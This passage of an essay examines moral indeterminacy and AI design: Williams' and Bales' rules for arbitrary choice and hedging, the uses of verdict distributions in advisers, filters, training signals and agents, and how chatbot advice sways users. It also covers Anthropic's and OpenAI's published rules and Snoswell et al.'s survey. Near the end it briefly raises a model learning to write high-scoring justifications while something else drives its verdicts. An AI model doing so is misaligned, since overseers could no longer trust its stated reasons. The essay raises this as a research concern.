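Anna must also make up her mind in a stronger sense than when she picks one of two equally good cupcakes, which commits her to nothing. If she votes for Mary, she commits herself to treating words like hers as a promise in future, and she comes to believe that they were one.

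Choosing arbitrarily is also uncomfortable. Having voted for Mary, Anna must think that voting for Fred would have been wrong, although she could just as easily have decided the other way. In her own view, she did the right thing by an unreliable method. Williams therefore expects a moral agent to avoid such choices where possible. For example, if you have promised to bring a bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon. A system that has to act should likewise look for a clearly permissible option before choosing arbitrarily.

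Williams does not claim to have shown that this theory is right. Another candidate theory chooses the option that comes closest to being fully permissible. It picks the spoon without referring to unreliable methods, but it requires truth to come in degrees.

### Repeated choices

An agent that settles the same indeterminate question differently on different occasions can end up worse off by any standard. In the earlier example of the two charities, every exchange rate from 1 to 3 units of art per unit of relief is acceptable.

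1. You are about to make an arts donation worth 10.01 units. Someone offers to replace it with a donation to the homeless charity that produces 6 units of relief. You settle on a rate of 3, at which the relief is worth 18, and accept.
2. The next day, someone offers to replace the homeless donation with an arts donation worth 10 units. You settle on a rate of 1, at which the relief is worth 6, and accept.

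Each swap was permissible when you made it, but together they have left you with 10 units of art instead of 10.01, which is a loss at every acceptable rate. To avoid such losses, Williams requires the first resolution to bind later choices. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* applies the same theory of choice to conflicts between values such as these.

The binding resolution has two possible interpretations in Williams's earlier paper. The agent may stay uncertain and merely keep a record so that its actions don't conflict, or it may arbitrarily form a real judgment. Record-keeping seems better suited to software, because a system can follow a stored rate without telling anyone the rate is correct.

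But a record kept by one agent is not enough when many copies of the same model act separately. If one copy makes the first swap and another makes the second, the donor still loses. The developer can prevent this by giving all copies the same rate, but then one arbitrary choice decides everyone's case. That choice affects far more people than a person's decision about their own promise.

### Dominated options and hedging

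Bales (2017) shows in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* that the rule allows some absurd choices. Alice is about to enter the machine, and it will be indeterminate whether the woman who comes out is Alice. Alice can arrange for this woman to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch Alice's brother receive $100,000. Alice wants money for herself. She values her brother's money as much as her own if she watches him receive it, but otherwise she would rather he had none.

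If the woman is Alice, the brother's $100,000 is best, followed by the $20,000 and then the $1. If the woman is someone else, Alice doesn't care how much that woman gets, so the $20,000 and the $1 are tied for best. The rule therefore permits the $1, because it is among the best options on one resolution. But the $20,000 is better than the $1 on one resolution and no worse on the other, so nobody should choose the $1.

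This also weakens Williams's defence of the rule, that nobody can criticise a permitted choice while staying neutral. A neutral person can compare the $1 with the $20,000 under each resolution and criticise Alice for choosing the $1.

Such dominated options are easy to rule out, but it is harder to say whether an agent may hedge by choosing an option that is second best on every resolution, such as Anna's divided vote. Bales finds both answers plausible and offers principles for each.

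| Principle | What Anna may do |
|---|---|
| Modest: an option must be best on some resolution and not dominated | Vote for Mary or vote for Fred |
| Ordinal hedging: an option must not be dominated | Any of the three |
| Cardinal hedging: add up an option's values over all resolutions and take the highest total | Divide her vote |

Ordinal hedging ignores how much the options differ. Bertha will soon enter the machine too, and she can take $100 now, have $1,000 go to the woman who comes out, or take $50.01 now and have another $50.01 go to that woman. The last option pays Bertha two cents more than the first if she is that woman, and $49.99 less if she isn't. Ordinal hedging allows it anyway, because no other option is at least as good on both resolutions. Cardinal hedging rejects it, because Bertha's payoffs on the two resolutions add up to $150.03, compared with $200 for the first option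 and $1,000 for the second.

When a vague word can be resolved in two ways, cardinal hedging ranks options exactly as averaging with a credence of one half in each does. A developer can therefore deny that there is a hidden fact and still build an agent that acts as if there were one. Bales acknowledges that the equal weights are open to question, since the woman who leaves the machine might resemble Alice more closely in one case than in another. Vote shares are a poor choice of weights because they measure how many people hold a view, and a view that few people hold can still be an admissible way of resolving a vague word.

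### Four uses compared

The table applies the four outputs to an adviser that talks to a person, a filter that publishes or blocks content, a training signal that shapes another model, and an agent that has to act. Each cell lists what the output permits, then what can go wrong.

| Use | Point prediction | Verdict distribution | Abstention | Indeterminacy flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A clear answer; hides half of the opinions | An honest report of division; users may take popularity for truth | Leaves the choice to the user; may leave them without help | Ends a futile search for facts; excuses wrongdoing if mistaken |
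| Content filter | An instant decision; a tiny majority decides everything | A threshold that suits the costs; someone must choose the population | Review by a person; the item needs a default while it waits | A reason for review; no instruction to publish or block |
| Training signal | A simple target; teaches false certainty | A target that keeps the split; also teaches shared prejudices | Removes doubtful labels; leaves behaviour on hard cases to chance | A lesson in withholding verdicts; spreads any error to the new model |
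| Agent | An immediate act; may rest on a near tie | Compromise or hedging; does not itself select an act | A pause or a handover; inaction has effects too | Freedom to resolve the question; resolutions may conflict |

An adviser has the easiest task, because the user makes the decision and the adviser can both report the split and abstain from giving a verdict.

A filter can't publish half a story, but it can act on an even split if the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose a share *p* of readers would object to a story. Publishing costs each of them 3 units of annoyance, and blocking costs each of the others 1 unit. Blocking is then better if

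1 − *p* < 3*p*,

which means when *p* is more than one quarter. At an even split, the filter should block the story. With the costs reversed, it should publish. The decision is a compromise between readers in Robinson's sense, and the filter does not have to take any view on whether the act in the story was wrong.

Keeping the vote shares in the training signal does not prevent overconfidence if the developer uses them as rewards. Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.51 for answering "wrong" and 0.49 for answering "not wrong". It gets the most reward by answering "wrong" every time, so training pushes it towards that answer even though people are almost evenly split. The developer should instead have the model state a distribution and reward it with a proper scoring rule.

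The agent is the hardest case because it has to act, and a vote share doesn't determine an action. If it can find a clearly permissible option or hand the decision to somebody with the authority to make it, it should probably do so. Otherwise, the developer has to choose one of the decision rules above for it. If the question is whether an email on Saturday breaks someone's promise not to work at the weekend, an arbitrary but consistent answer does little harm. But on assisted death, one side may be right, and an agent that treats the choice between them as arbitrary assumes that neither is.

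### How advice affects users

An adviser that leaves the decision to the user can still influence it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT at different times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it gave opposite answers. They then showed people its advice for or against the sacrifice and asked them to judge a trolley dilemma. People's judgments shifted toward the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence.

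That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and trolley dilemmas are unlike most questions people bring to an adviser. But later systems may be more persuasive, since people rate their moral reasoning highly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found seven that used some form of "moral Turing test", in which people compare human and machine moral judgments. Several, including Dillion and colleagues' (2025) comparison of a language model with an expert ethicist, reported that people rated the machine's output as equal to or better than human reasoning in some contexts. High ratings don't prove that anyone changed their mind, but they make users less likely to dismiss the advice.

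If verdicts sway people, a predictor can produce the majority it predicts. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided, the predictor gives them all the verdict "it's wrong", and one in ten of those who disagreed is persuaded. The next poll will show a split of 550 to 450. A developer who retrains on that poll will find a real majority for a verdict that was first chosen arbitrarily. If the predictor instead gives each user a verdict at random, the total may stay even, but many people will have changed their answer because of a random draw they didn't know about.

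A report that people are evenly divided could affect users' views even though it appears to favour neither side. A user who thought that nearly everyone shared their view might become less sure of it, and another might conclude that the question has no answer. Two balanced arguments might also persuade unequally if one is better written. A developer could test for these effects by asking people for a verdict, showing each person one of a verdict, a vote share, a pair of arguments or an unrelated text, and then asking again. The experiment should record confidence as well as verdicts, because equal shifts in both directions would leave the overall vote unchanged. It should also ask whether people now think the question has a right answer, to see whether they mistake an even split for the lack of one.

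### Developers' published rules

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, its family of general language models, bears on these choices. The company released it in January 2026 and expects it to evolve, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic wants Claude to be a good and wise agent, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic argues that people "do not need to resolve these difficult philosophical questions" before trying to be ethical, and hopes that the same is true of Claude.

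Under the constitution, the model should show "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions. Lawfare explains this as presenting balanced perspectives instead of advocating one. If a user asks about legalising assisted death, a suitable reply would set out both sides without giving a verdict. Anna's half-promise is a private matter, so the rule does not obviously apply, and the model has to rely on its general judgment.

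The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates fixed requirements from defaults that users or developers can override. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the user-level rules in an earlier version. A default of this kind lets a user ask for the case for one side, which resembles the steerable form of pluralism described earlier.

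OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, "even when some people might disagree with the result". It justifies this by the value of human autonomy and intellectual freedom. This lets a system act when people disagree by settling who has authority over it, without determining which answer is right.

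Such rules leave much to interpretation. OpenAI had people rank four possible replies to each prompt and compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model instructed to apply the Spec. The company acknowledges that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the result depends partly on which model does the ranking.

To follow a rule about contested questions, a model must also predict which questions people disagree about. If it treats a nearly unanimous question as disputed, its reply will be falsely balanced, and if it misses a real division, it may take a side when its developer wanted it to withhold its opinion. A good verdict distribution would help prevent both errors, but the developer would still have to decide how much disagreement makes a question contested, and among whom.

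### Reasoning quality and steerability

If reasonable people disagree about a case, it is odd to mark a model wrong for siding with the minority. Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should pay less attention to whether a model's verdicts match a reference answer and more to how well the model reasons and whether users can steer it. Their survey, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, covers work from 2020 to 2025.

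| What the papers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Evaluated verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Tested consistency across similar or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of reasoning | 27 |
| Tested steerability | 13 |
| Tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information | 3 |

Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the test cases have the morally relevant details already picked out, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. A real user may describe a family quarrel at length without mentioning the one fact that matters. A good adviser would ask for it, but only three of the papers tested anything like this.

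They propose four marks of a reasonable agent, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, in place of a single correct answer. The agent's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it supports them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. People can cooperate with such an agent even if they disagree with it, because they can predict how it will respond to reasons. If the agent is steerable, a user or community can then choose among the reasonable positions.

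The proposal suits the assisted death case well. A model that condemns the daughter and a model that defends her could both pass if each gives good reasons and sticks to them. The proposal needs only the assumption that people have no agreed way of finding the correct answer. Snoswell and colleagues sometimes suggest the more controversial claim that there isn't one, as when they say that such cases often have no single correct answer, but their proposal doesn't depend on it.

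A predictor's vote shares need a separate test, because scores for reasoning and steerability don't reflect several failures. A model may defend one side superbly but fail to predict that half of the population takes the other. It may follow every instruction about which values to apply and still estimate poorly how many people hold them. If millions of users consult the same model without steering it, they will all hear the same side, however reasonable it is.

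The proposal also needs a way to set the acceptable range. If the range consists of the views many people hold, researchers still need the vote shares that the proposal was meant to make less important, and a popular prejudice could count as reasonable. If experts set the range, they may disagree about where it ends. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, but elsewhere they describe this part of their proposal as untouched.

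A model's stated reasons may also not be what produced its verdict, and none of the surveyed papers tested this. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to study it. They also want examples of good moral reasoning for training a verifier, a model that scores other models' reasoning. Training a model against a verifier could improve its reasoning, but it could also teach the model to write justifications that score well while something else determines its verdicts. Changing one detail of a case at a time, as described earlier, would help catch this.

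Assessing a model's reasoning doesn't show whether a case is indeterminate, even when the reasoning is sound and actually produces the verdict. Two reasonable models may reach opposite verdicts on the half-promise because no fact settles it, or on assisted death because one has made a subtle moral mistake, and their reasoning could get the same scores in both cases.
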